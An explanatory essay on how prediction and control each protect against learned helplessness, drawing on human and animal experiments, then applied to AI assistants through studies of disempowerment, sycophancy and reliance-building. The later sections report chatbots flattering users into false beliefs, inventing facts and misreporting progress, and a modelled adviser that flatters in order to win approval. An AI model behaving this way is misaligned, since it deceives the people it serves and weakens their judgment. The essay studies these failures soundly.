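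An experiment that separates prediction from control needs four groups: one with both, one with control only, one with prediction only, and one with neither. *Isolating the Effects of Control, Choice, and Prediction* (Langlois, Cramer and Mohagen, 2002) illustrates three of these with rain. Someone who seeds the clouds and expects a shower has both, someone who has heard the forecast has prediction only, and someone caught in a sudden storm has neither. Control without prediction is harder to arrange, and several researchers left that group out. They therefore could not compare everyone who had control with everyone who didn't while keeping prediction the same in both groups.

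### Students and noise

Burger and Arkin (1980), in *Prediction, Control, and Learned Helplessness*, exposed people to blasts of noise, then gave them a memory task and measured their mood. People who could neither control nor predict the blasts did worse on the task and felt more depressed than people who heard no noise. People who believed they could control the blasts, or who could predict them, showed neither effect. Burger and Arkin took this to suggest that perceived control and predictability serve the same function.

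The result is not enough to support that conclusion. Suppose people who hear no noise remember 20 words on average, people who can control the noise remember 19, and people who can predict it remember 17. If the experiment is too small to detect a difference of less than 4 words, neither group would differ detectably from the people who heard no noise, even though the prediction group lost three times as many words as the control group.

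The "control only" group had no more power over the noise than the group with neither condition. According to Cramer and Perreault, the experimenters led these people to believe that solving an anagram would halve the length of the blasts that followed, but the blasts came at random times and lasted for random periods whatever they did. Believing that they had control was enough to protect their mood and performance.

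Koffman's master's thesis at the University of Manitoba, *Effects of Unpredictability and Uncontrollability in the Induction of Learned Helplessness*, used a similar design with 120 psychology students. Four groups of 20 worked on 30 pattern puzzles. None of the answer choices was right, so the experimenter could tell every student that half of their answers were correct, in an order fixed beforehand. An unpleasant tone sounded on 15 of the puzzles. For two groups, it followed every answer marked wrong and no others, which gave the students the impression that they could prevent it by answering well. For the other two, it followed answers marked right and wrong equally often. The experimenter also pointed to a card reading "noise trial", either just before the tone, as a warning, or after it had started.

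Two further groups did no puzzles, and only one of them heard the tones. All six groups then worked through anagrams whose letters were always scrambled in the same order. Koffman counted how many anagrams each student needed before solving three in a row in under 15 seconds each.

| Group | Average number of anagrams needed |
|---|---|
| No noise | 4.65 |
| Apparent control and a warning | 5.15 |
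| Apparent control only | 7.20 |
| A warning only | 9.65 |
| Noise without puzzles | 11.50 |
| Neither control nor a warning | 14.25 |

When the groups are averaged in pairs, students with apparent control needed 6.2 anagrams, compared with 12.0 for those without it, and students with a warning needed 7.4, compared with 10.7 for those without one. Control accounted for about 20% of the variation between students and the warning for about 7%, so Koffman judged lack of control to be the more powerful cause of helplessness. Koffman also concluded that either condition alone is enough to prevent helplessness. This is a fair conclusion for control, because neither group with apparent control did significantly worse than students who heard no noise. It is doubtful for prediction, because students who had only a warning needed twice as many anagrams as those who heard no noise, and not significantly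 fewer than those who only listened to it.

Even the ranking of the two is uncertain, because the warnings barely made the noise seem more predictable. On a five-point scale, students rated its predictability 2.65 with warnings and 2.50 without. Apparent control made a much larger difference, with ratings of 3.75 for those who had it and 1.75 for those who didn't. A likely reason is that a tone followed every answer marked wrong, so for these students the experimenter's verdict was itself a warning. The groups meant to have only control could therefore also predict the noise, and some of the benefit that Koffman attributes to control may have come from prediction.

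Control and predictability may also affect different moods. Students without apparent control reported more depression, and those without a warning reported somewhat more anxiety, though the anxiety difference could be due to chance.

Whether people want a warning depends partly on whether they can act on it. Koffman describes a 1976 experiment by Averill, O'Brien and DeWitt, who let people choose between listening for a warning of an electric shock and listening to music. Depending on the condition, pressing a button after the warning prevented the shock always, two-thirds of the time, one-third of the time or never. When the button never worked, 65% of people preferred not to listen for the warning. As the button became more effective, more people chose to listen, and the listeners showed less stress than those who chose music.

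This result supports the view that prediction is valuable mainly as a means to control, but about a third of people still wanted to know about shocks they couldn't prevent. Other experiments on warnings have had conflicting results. In a 1974 experiment, most people chose longer or stronger shocks with a warning over shorter or weaker ones without one, while a 1975 report found little or no preference for warnings.

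### Dogs and warning tones

Experiments on animals can use harsher events and follow the effects for longer. Overmier and Wielkiewicz (1983), in *On unpredictability as a causal factor in "learned helplessness"*, gave dogs uncontrollable shocks. For some dogs a tone came before each shock, and for others the tones and shocks were unrelated. The dogs then had to escape or avoid shocks by learning which paw to lift for each of two visual signals. Dogs that had received unrelated tones and shocks learned worst. Dogs whose shocks had followed a tone learned about as well as dogs that had heard only tones.

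Unpredictable shocks alone don't seem to explain this result, because another group got shocks with no tones at all, which they couldn't have predicted either, and learned about as well as the dogs that could predict their shocks. Unlike both of these groups, the worst learners had heard tones that carried no information. Overmier and Wielkiewicz infer that these dogs had learned to treat signals in general as irrelevant. Similarly, rail passengers might stop reading a departure board that had been wrong for weeks, and keep ignoring it after the operator had repaired it.

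None of the dogs had any control over the first set of shocks, so the experiment can't show whether prediction matters more than control. The history of learned helplessness suggests that a warning does little for an animal that has no control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) recounts how Overmier and another graduate student discovered the effect by accident in the 1960s. They gave dogs 64 shocks, each paired with a tone, and most of the dogs later failed to learn to jump a low barrier to escape. Leaving out the tone made no difference. Maier and Seligman also wrote in 1976 that it didn't matter whether a signal came before the inescapable shocks.

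These findings are compatible with the 1983 experiment if the two tests measure different abilities. A dog facing a barrier has to try something, whereas a dog choosing between its paws has to work out which one each signal requires. Informative warnings could preserve an animal's attention to signals without preserving its willingness to try.

### The revised theory of learned helplessness

By 2016, Maier and Seligman had decided that their original theory "got it backward". They now think that passivity is the unlearned, default response to prolonged bad events, and that animals overcome it by learning that they can control an event.

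They changed their minds because of experiments on the brain, mostly in rats. In a typical experiment, rats receive shocks to the tail, and half of them can end each shock by turning a wheel. The others get the same shocks, but turning their wheels has no effect. Prolonged shocks strongly activate the dorsal raphe nucleus, a brainstem structure that releases the chemical messenger serotonin, and this activation causes the later passivity and fear. When a rat has control, part of its prefrontal cortex detects that turning the wheel ends the shock and reduces the brainstem's response.

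Two experiments described by Baratta and colleagues show that the protection depends more on this detection than on the control itself. In one, researchers silenced the prefrontal region while rats were turning the wheel. The rats learned to end the shocks as quickly as usual, but afterwards they were as passive and fearful as rats with no control. In the other, researchers used a drug to activate the same region in rats that could neither stop the shocks with their wheels nor tell when the shocks would end. These rats later escaped as well as if they had been in control.

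Experiencing control can also protect an animal for a long time. Young male rats that controlled their shocks at 35 days old did not become passive when they received uncontrollable shocks eight weeks later. Control over shocks even reduced the effects of a later defeat by another rat, which took place in a different room on a different floor.

In female rats, however, control gave no such protection, even though they turned the wheel as well as the males did. The females seemed to learn to turn it as a habit, using a different brain circuit. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, the females did benefit from control. Baratta and colleagues don't know whether humans show a similar difference.

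Some effects of the shocks were the same with or without control. Stress hormones rose by the same amount and for as long, and rats lost interest in sugar water and running to the same extent. Control made nearly all the difference to escape, however, so a researcher's conclusion about control would depend on which effect they measured.

The revised theory attributes the benefit to control and doesn't mention any separate benefit from prediction. But the wheel experiments have the same limitation as the 1967 dog experiment, because rats that could end a shock could also foresee its end. A better test would add a group of rats that couldn't stop the shocks but got a signal shortly before each one ended.

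Some evidence from people is consistent with this. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, participants who repeatedly heard unpleasant sounds they couldn't control became less likely to avoid them. When they then gained control in a new setting, they started avoiding the sounds again. Those whose behaviour changed most also had more activity in a prefrontal region.

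### Control without prediction

In 1992, Nickels, Cramer and Gural found a way to give people control over something they couldn't predict. They defined control as making a difference to an outcome, whether or not the person knows what difference they are making. Someone who orders from a menu in a language they can't read has control in this sense, because the dish that arrives depends on what they point to. Some psychologists had thought it impossible to give people control over something unpredictable, or at least to convince them that they had it.

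Cramer and Perreault had participants listen to an unpleasant noise until a device counted down to zero. One of two identical-looking plugs made the countdown fast and the other made it slow. Either the participant picked a plug without knowing which was which, or the experimenter chose one by tossing a coin. Half of each group could see how fast the device was counting. People who saw the countdown were more confident about how long the noise would last, and people who picked the plug themselves felt more influence over it. Each condition changed a different feeling, which is good evidence that people can tell predictability and control apart.

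But the people with control had also made a choice, and the others hadn't. Langlois and colleagues therefore tested whether choosing is enough to make people feel in control. They told 63 students that they would have to proofread medical texts for either 2 or 20 minutes, depending on a card in one of two envelopes. One group chose between envelopes with different times. Another chose between envelopes that a sign said contained the same time. A third group also had envelopes with the same time, but a coin toss determined which one they got. Only the first group felt noticeably more in control; the second group, whose choice couldn't matter, felt no more in control than the third.

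The students in the first group were right that their choice made a difference, but it didn't improve their prospects. If they picked an envelope at random, they could expect to work for

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 20 = 11 \text{ minutes},$$

and they could have expected exactly the same if a coin had picked it for them. They felt more control and were no more able to get the short task. To use their choice, they would have had to know which envelope was which. This is the clearest case in these experiments of control that is worth nothing without prediction.

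All three groups felt about equally helpless. Langlois and colleagues suggest this was because none knew how long they would have to work. If so, people may feel in control because their choices matter, yet still feel helpless because they can't predict the results.

How much control people have may have little effect on how much control they feel. In a 1997 experiment by Cramer, Nickels and Gural, participants placed 24 cards in a machine, and their decisions affected the length of a noise for none, 6, 12 or 18 of the cards. People whose decisions never mattered felt less control than the rest, but those whose decisions mattered for 18 cards felt no more control than those whose decisions mattered for 6.

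Cramer and Perreault tested whether people need to know they are making a choice to feel in control. They asked 285 students to write their birth year with either two digits or four, and told some of them only afterwards that this would decide how long they spent on a boring task. Students who were told that the format made a difference rated their control at 3.55 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.78 for those told that it didn't. Neither knowing this when they wrote the year nor finding out how long the task would be made a significant difference to their ratings.

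This effect is small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in the ratings. Telling people that their choice made a difference before asking how much control they had also invites them to repeat what they were told. Even so, those with control rated it below the middle of the scale on average. Many of them may have reasonably thought that picking a date format without knowing its effect gave them little control.

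### The star machines

Yiu and colleagues tested which systems people choose when they need to produce a particular result, whereas the noise experiments measured feelings and after-effects. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three imaginary machines, each with slots of different sizes. Putting a star in a slot produced another star, which could be larger, smaller or the same size.

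| Machine | What it did | What the researchers called it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Made the same size of star from every slot | Controllable |
| Second | Made large stars from the large slot, medium from the medium and small from the small | Controllable and variable |
| Third | Made stars of random sizes from every slot | Variable |

The name of the first machine is a little misleading. Its output was predictable, and its user could get a star of that size whenever they wanted one, but changing the slot made no difference, so there was almost nothing to control. The second machine was both predictable and controllable. The third was neither, because nobody could predict or influence what it would produce.

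After watching each machine nine times, participants had to make a star smaller than any they had seen. Each machine now had a new, extra-small slot, and 81% of the adults and 46% of the children correctly chose the one on the second machine. When they then had to make hats of three sizes, the adults chose a suitable slot 87% of the time and the children 56%. Both groups also did better than chance when the machines made light bulbs and the slots set the brightness, so they had learned a relationship they could apply to new objects.

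The random machine could have produced many of the things participants needed, but few adults relied on it. Only 5% of adults used it for the extra-small star, compared with 20% of children.

The researchers also asked which machine people would keep for work, to make new things. The second machine was the favourite, chosen by 75% of adults and about 49% of children. The paper says that 20% of children and 66.7% of adults chose the random machine, but the figure for adults can't be right, because three-quarters of them had chosen a different one. The paper's own statistics show what happened. It gives a score of −6.20 for the random machine, which is how many standard errors the result lay below the third of choices expected by chance. With 120 adults, that makes the true share

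$$\frac{1}{3} - 6.20\sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{2}{3}}{120}} \approx 0.067,$$

or 8 people. The decimal point is evidently in the wrong place, and the figure should be 6.67%. The same calculation gives about 18% for the first machine, and the three shares then add up to 100%.

For work, adults preferred the machine that was only predictable to the one that was neither predictable nor controllable, by nearly three to one. But four times as many chose the machine that was both. They therefore valued predictability even without control, but valued it much more when they also had control. The experiment can't show how much they would value control without predictability, because it included no machine in which each slot had a different but unknown effect.

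People's preferences changed when the researchers asked which machine they would keep to play with. Adults still favoured the second, but its share fell to 59%, and the random machine's share rose to about 20%, by the same calculation. The children split about equally among the three. A preference for predictability therefore depends on what people want the machine for, since a machine that surprises its user may be good to play with even if it is a poor tool.

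In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, the slots controlled size on one machine and brightness on the other. Each machine also had another feature that varied at random. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 80% of adults and 73% of children chose the one that controlled size, and the results for brightness were similar. Participants didn't need a system to be predictable in every respect, as long as they could predict and control the feature they cared about.

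The wish to affect things appears very early. Yiu and colleagues cite experiments from the 1970s in which researchers connected a baby's foot to a mobile with a ribbon. Babies as young as three months kicked to make it move. In similar experiments, babies smiled and cooed when their own movements reliably caused an effect, but not when the same effect happened regardless of what they did. They kept making the mobile move even after they had stopped watching it, apart from a quick glance to check that it still worked.

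### AI assistants

In *Controllable Complementarity*, people liked having control over AI teammates even when it didn't improve results. Outside the laboratory, people also seem willing to tolerate a lot of unpredictability from an assistant that makes them feel more capable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used AI chatbots every day, through diaries, interviews, and observations at home and at work between April and June 2025. Participants most often said that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives.

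Those who felt this way kept using the chatbots after serious failures. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. She was repeatedly assured that the work was nearly done, but the chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with much more important things, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student who received a made-up figure in investment advice laughed it off, saying, "It isn't supposed to be reliable."

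These people couldn't predict when their assistant would fail, but they usually had other ways to get the job done. The business owner could still make her own slides, though it meant a stressful night. The student expected some mistakes but couldn't foresee any particular one, which was still enough for him to know not to trust an important figure without checking it.

The study can't show how common this attitude is. It recruited people who already used chatbots daily, so it excluded anyone who had given up on them because of their mistakes. Several of the researchers work at Google, which sells a chatbot. Everyone in the study used AI, so there was no comparison group to show what they would have achieved without it.

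Beacock and colleagues caution that feeling more capable may not mean having more power. Some of the gains people described were plainly real. One man couldn't name the part he needed to fix a door, so he photographed it and a chatbot identified it. Other gains are harder to judge. A woman in Singapore credited AI with her higher pay and the respect of her male colleagues, but she might have earned both through experience. Some participants also feared that they were losing abilities. One had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum, and worried that he was "getting dumb".

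The participants who reported the largest gains tended to have the least predictable lives. One American with several jobs and little support from friends or family used a chatbot as her trainer, nutritionist and adviser. For someone in her position, even an unreliable assistant may be better than having nobody to ask. But participants who felt more capable in their own lives rarely felt they could influence AI's effects on society. A German actor and writer said, "I can't stop it. It's just going to happen."

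## When people can predict and control a system and still lose power

Suppose a man suspects his sister of taking money from their elderly mother's bank account. He asks about it to an AI assistant that always takes its user's side and follows every instruction. The assistant agrees that the withdrawals look like theft and, at his request, writes a letter accusing his sister, which he sends. In fact, she had been withdrawing cash to pay their mother's carer, and she now refuses to speak to him.

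The assistant in this invented example is easy to predict and control. The man knew that it would agree with him and write the letter, and he could have stopped it at any point. Yet he now has less power to protect his mother, as he wanted to do, because he has driven away the person who was helping to look after her.

Suppose the assistant goes on agreeing with him for months, and he comes to care more about beating his sister in court than about his mother's welfare, which would have appalled him at the start. He may now get exactly what he wants, but only because his aim has changed. His false belief and his changed aim raise different problems for anyone who thinks predictability and control are enough for empowerment.

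### How often assistants distort beliefs and decisions

*Who's in Charge?* counts a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that doesn't express their view.

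Empowerment in this sense is narrower than power in general. A prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values counts as empowered, even though they can do very little. Following someone else's advice isn't disempowering by itself, since a patient who trusts a good doctor may be getting what they want.

The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on such a short scale.

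Transcripts rarely show a user's values or what they did next, so the ratings mostly measure the *potential* for disempowerment. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, and found users who had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and users who had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the assistant.

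The man's case resembles the most common pattern, in which Claude distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with what they already suspected, frequently about other people's thoughts and motives. It seldom invented facts to do so. Users asked for this agreement and built on it. Others asked for the exact wording of messages to partners or relatives, and some regretted sending them. "It wasn't me," one wrote. These users decided whether to send the messages, but *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that making the final choice to use an AI system's output doesn't by itself establish control over the action that output carries out.

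Users don't reliably notice the problem. They gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those where they had adopted distorted beliefs. They did so less often for conversations that had led them to act against their values, in which they often expressed regret. Feeling capable is also an unreliable sign of empowerment. Beacock and colleagues found that users with little conviction often deferred to a chatbot's expertise. This put them at higher risk of repeating themselves without progress until the task failed, even if they felt more capable overall.

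The study covers one company's assistant and looks at each conversation separately. It also can't show what the same people would have believed or done without Claude. Someone convinced that their neighbours are spying on them may have been just as convinced before talking to Claude. The results are good evidence that assistants can reinforce false beliefs while doing what users ask, but they don't show how much power people lose as a result.

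### Does it help to know that an assistant flatters?

The man knew that his assistant would agree with him, so he could have discounted its opinion. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used simulations to test how much such knowledge helps. Their simulated user reasons perfectly from the evidence and starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, the user states a view, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An honest chatbot picks one at random, while a flattering chatbot reports whatever best supports the user's view, even if it must make something up.

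A user who assumes that the chatbot is honest will multiply the odds of the false claim by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, each time a report supports it. Since

$$1.5^{12} \approx 130,$$

twelve more reports for the false claim than for the true one will make an undecided user more than 99% sure of it. Over 100 rounds, a chatbot that always flattered did this to half of the simulated users.

Stopping the chatbot from making things up helped, but it could still choose which facts to mention. When the user favours the false claim, an honest chatbot's report supports it 40% of the time. A chatbot that picks whichever of two true facts better fits the user's view can support the false claim whenever at least one of the facts does, which happens $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ of the time.

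Users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them, but not how often, did much better. They could usually detect heavy flattery from the pattern of replies. But a chatbot that flattered them in 10% to 50% of its replies still led more of them to become confident in something false than an honest chatbot did.

An ideal reasoner who starts undecided, and whose assumptions about flattery are right on average, will become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about one time in a hundred. Real people may not use what they know as well. After weeks of talking to a chatbot, Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was "trapped in a false universe". Chandra and colleagues report that he eventually suspected the chatbot of flattering him, but his delusion continued.

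### An adviser that gains influence

People can also foresee every answer an assistant gives and still miss a gradual change in how much they rely on it. Oberman models this with an adviser that can only talk. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice in round $t$. The rest of the time, they do what they would have done anyway. Their reliance changes according to

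$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

where $\eta$ is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. If every message has an $\eta$ of 0.1 and reliance never fades, a person who starts by ignoring the adviser will follow it 10% of the time after one message, 19% after two and 88% after twenty.

The adviser's reward is the user's approval. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance, for example by flattering the user. The less helpful answer earns less approval now, but a user who relies more on the adviser will question its answers less and rate them higher later.

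In Oberman's numerical example, a flattering message costs 0.1 units of approval and raises a new user's reliance by one percentage point. This adds 0.01 units of approval to every later round, and the adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. Flattering the user at the start of a conversation of $n$ rounds therefore earns back

$$0.01\,\big(0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{\,n-1}\big).$$

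That comes to 0.097 for 15 rounds and 0.102 for 16. The adviser therefore does best never to flatter in a 15-round conversation, but to start flattering in a 16-round one. The exact switching point depends on the numbers chosen, but the general reason for the switch is that a longer relationship gives the adviser more time to make up the loss.

A safety check before launch can miss this problem, because each message may look harmless and the person comes to rely on the adviser only later. A fixed cap on reliance limits how much the person can lose of what they could otherwise guarantee for themselves. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice the person has already followed, such as the letter to the sister.

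The person seems to have control, since they can ignore any message. But in the equation, only the adviser's messages and time change their reliance, so the model assumes, without explaining why, that they can't choose to resist. It also leaves out people who use advice to make a different plan, like a driver who takes a suggested detour as a sign of traffic and finds another route. The model shows how an adviser could gain influence, but it doesn't measure how often real assistants do.

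Oberman also considers an adviser that always recommends what the person would have done anyway. The results stay the same, but the person can guarantee less and less, since they couldn't resist if the advice turned bad. This adviser is in the position of the kindly master. But the model doesn't cover the man's changed aim, because it treats people's goals as fixed.

### When the goals themselves can change

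We can say that the man has lost power even though he gets what he now wants only if we judge him by what he used to want, or by what he would want on reflection. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that nobody has found a sound way to do this. People haven't fully settled what they want, and conversations can change it, whether they involve good counsel or manipulation.

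People usually tell counsel from manipulation by asking whose will lies behind an action. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, the result seems to be Bob's doing. Byrnes thinks this intuition treats a person's will as something without causes, but hunger, upbringing and circumstances all shape what people want. The better an AI system can predict how its words will affect someone, the less sense it makes to treat some of their wishes as truly their own. People also tend to say "counsel" when they approve of an influence and "manipulation" when they don't, so an AI system could gradually change what people want while calling this helpful advice.

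Byrnes considers several tests that might separate counsel from manipulation:

- *Would the person want the same thing if the AI system had done nothing?* True information can also change what people want. Proof that his sister had been paying the carer would change the man's mind, and he would be glad to have it.
- *Would they want it after unlimited reflection in good conditions?* This is more promising, but reflection may not lead to a single answer, and it isn't clear how to train an AI system to aim for it.
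- *Was the system trying to influence what they ended up wanting?* A system that didn't care what people concluded would explain things badly. Good teachers notice when someone is confused and look for a better explanation, and new beliefs often bring new wishes.
- *Do they still pursue their goals in clever ways that are hard to predict?* So might someone whom an AI system had brainwashed into wanting as many paperclips as possible.

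Byrnes wants a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into AI systems far more capable than people. Recognising clear cases requires much less precision. For example, lying about the button is manipulation even if nobody can say exactly where manipulation begins.

Another approach is to ask whether a person would trust the change beforehand. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, discusses a version of the "Reflection Principle", which tells people to defer to the opinions they expect to hold later, unless they will have lost information. A person has reason to trust an opinion they expect to form after reading their mother's bank statements, but not one they expect to form after drinking a bottle of whisky. *Legitimate Deliberation* proposes that AI systems aim at "legitimate" reasoning, a broader idea that generalises logical validity. People would still have to work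 out which influences are legitimate, and do so in advance, because, as Byrnes points out, a successfully brainwashed person is happy about it afterwards.

### Can predictability or control cover these cases?

A defender of predictability can reply that the man knew what the assistant would write, but not how months of agreement would affect him. On this view, a system is predictable only if people can also foresee its effects on themselves.

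This works fairly well for false beliefs. The man couldn't have foreseen that he would be wrong about his sister without knowing that she was innocent, but he could have foreseen that the assistant would call her a thief whether or not she was one. Its agreement was therefore no evidence of her guilt, and he had reason to ask the carer before sending the letter.

Predictability works less well as a criterion when people's aims change. Suppose someone accurately warns a man that in six months he will want to ruin his sister. He could act on the warning, but the change would be a loss because he objects to it, whether or not he foresaw it. People expecting their first child often foresee that their priorities will change, and many welcome it. A forecast of how someone's goals will change doesn't show whether the change makes them worse off.

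Someone who defends control as a criterion can point out that Chin and colleagues already treat setting goals as part of control. They can also say that the man with the false belief had full control over the assistant but not over the outcome, because he couldn't reliably protect his mother while he was wrong about who was helping her.

To account for the man's changed aim, the defender has to show that the man no longer sets his own goals. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) calls setting one's own goals the "authorship" of a decision and separates it from the accuracy of the beliefs behind the decision. A system can influence a decision through warmth, framing or gentle repetition without the user noticing, so the user's consent isn't evidence that the decision was their own. But the man's assistant never suggested a goal. The anger was his own, and the assistant agreed with him. Whether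 he set his new goal himself therefore depends on which influences are compatible with setting one's own goals, the problem Byrnes raised.

These replies defend the two criteria against the problem of false beliefs if predictability includes a system's effects on the user and control means control over outcomes. To handle changed aims, both replies need a further condition, such as that people's goals change only in ways they would accept beforehand if they understood what was happening. This condition is in substance a third criterion, even if one calls it part of control, because a person can predict and command a system perfectly without meeting it.

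### A wider test of AI assistants

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models for behaviour that supports human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. For each of six kinds of behaviour, an AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another AI model graded the replies, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault.

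| Behaviour | What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respect an unusual goal | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guide a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
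| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become the user's partner or adviser | 33.0% |

An assistant that always agrees and obeys could score well on avoiding value manipulation and badly on correcting misinformation. The companies' results were also uneven. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1%. xAI's models were the best at correcting misinformation, with 50.6%, and the worst at leaving important decisions to users, with 17.8%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants.

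The test for value manipulation also covers only a small part of what worries Byrnes. The imaginary users care strongly about something odd, such as palindromes, and must weigh it against a conventional benefit, such as money. The assistant loses points for steering them towards the conventional benefit. Sturgeon and colleagues chose strange values partly to avoid triggering the models' safety filters. Each test is a single exchange, so it can't detect an assistant that changes someone's goals over months.

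People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people graded some of the replies, their agreement with one another was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The AI grader agreed better with their average score, at 0.58, but that doesn't show that the criteria are right. An experienced user may prefer a good guess to a clarifying question, and some people want an AI companion. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on maintaining social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. The lower score is worse for users only if they are better off with an assistant that declines requests for companionship.
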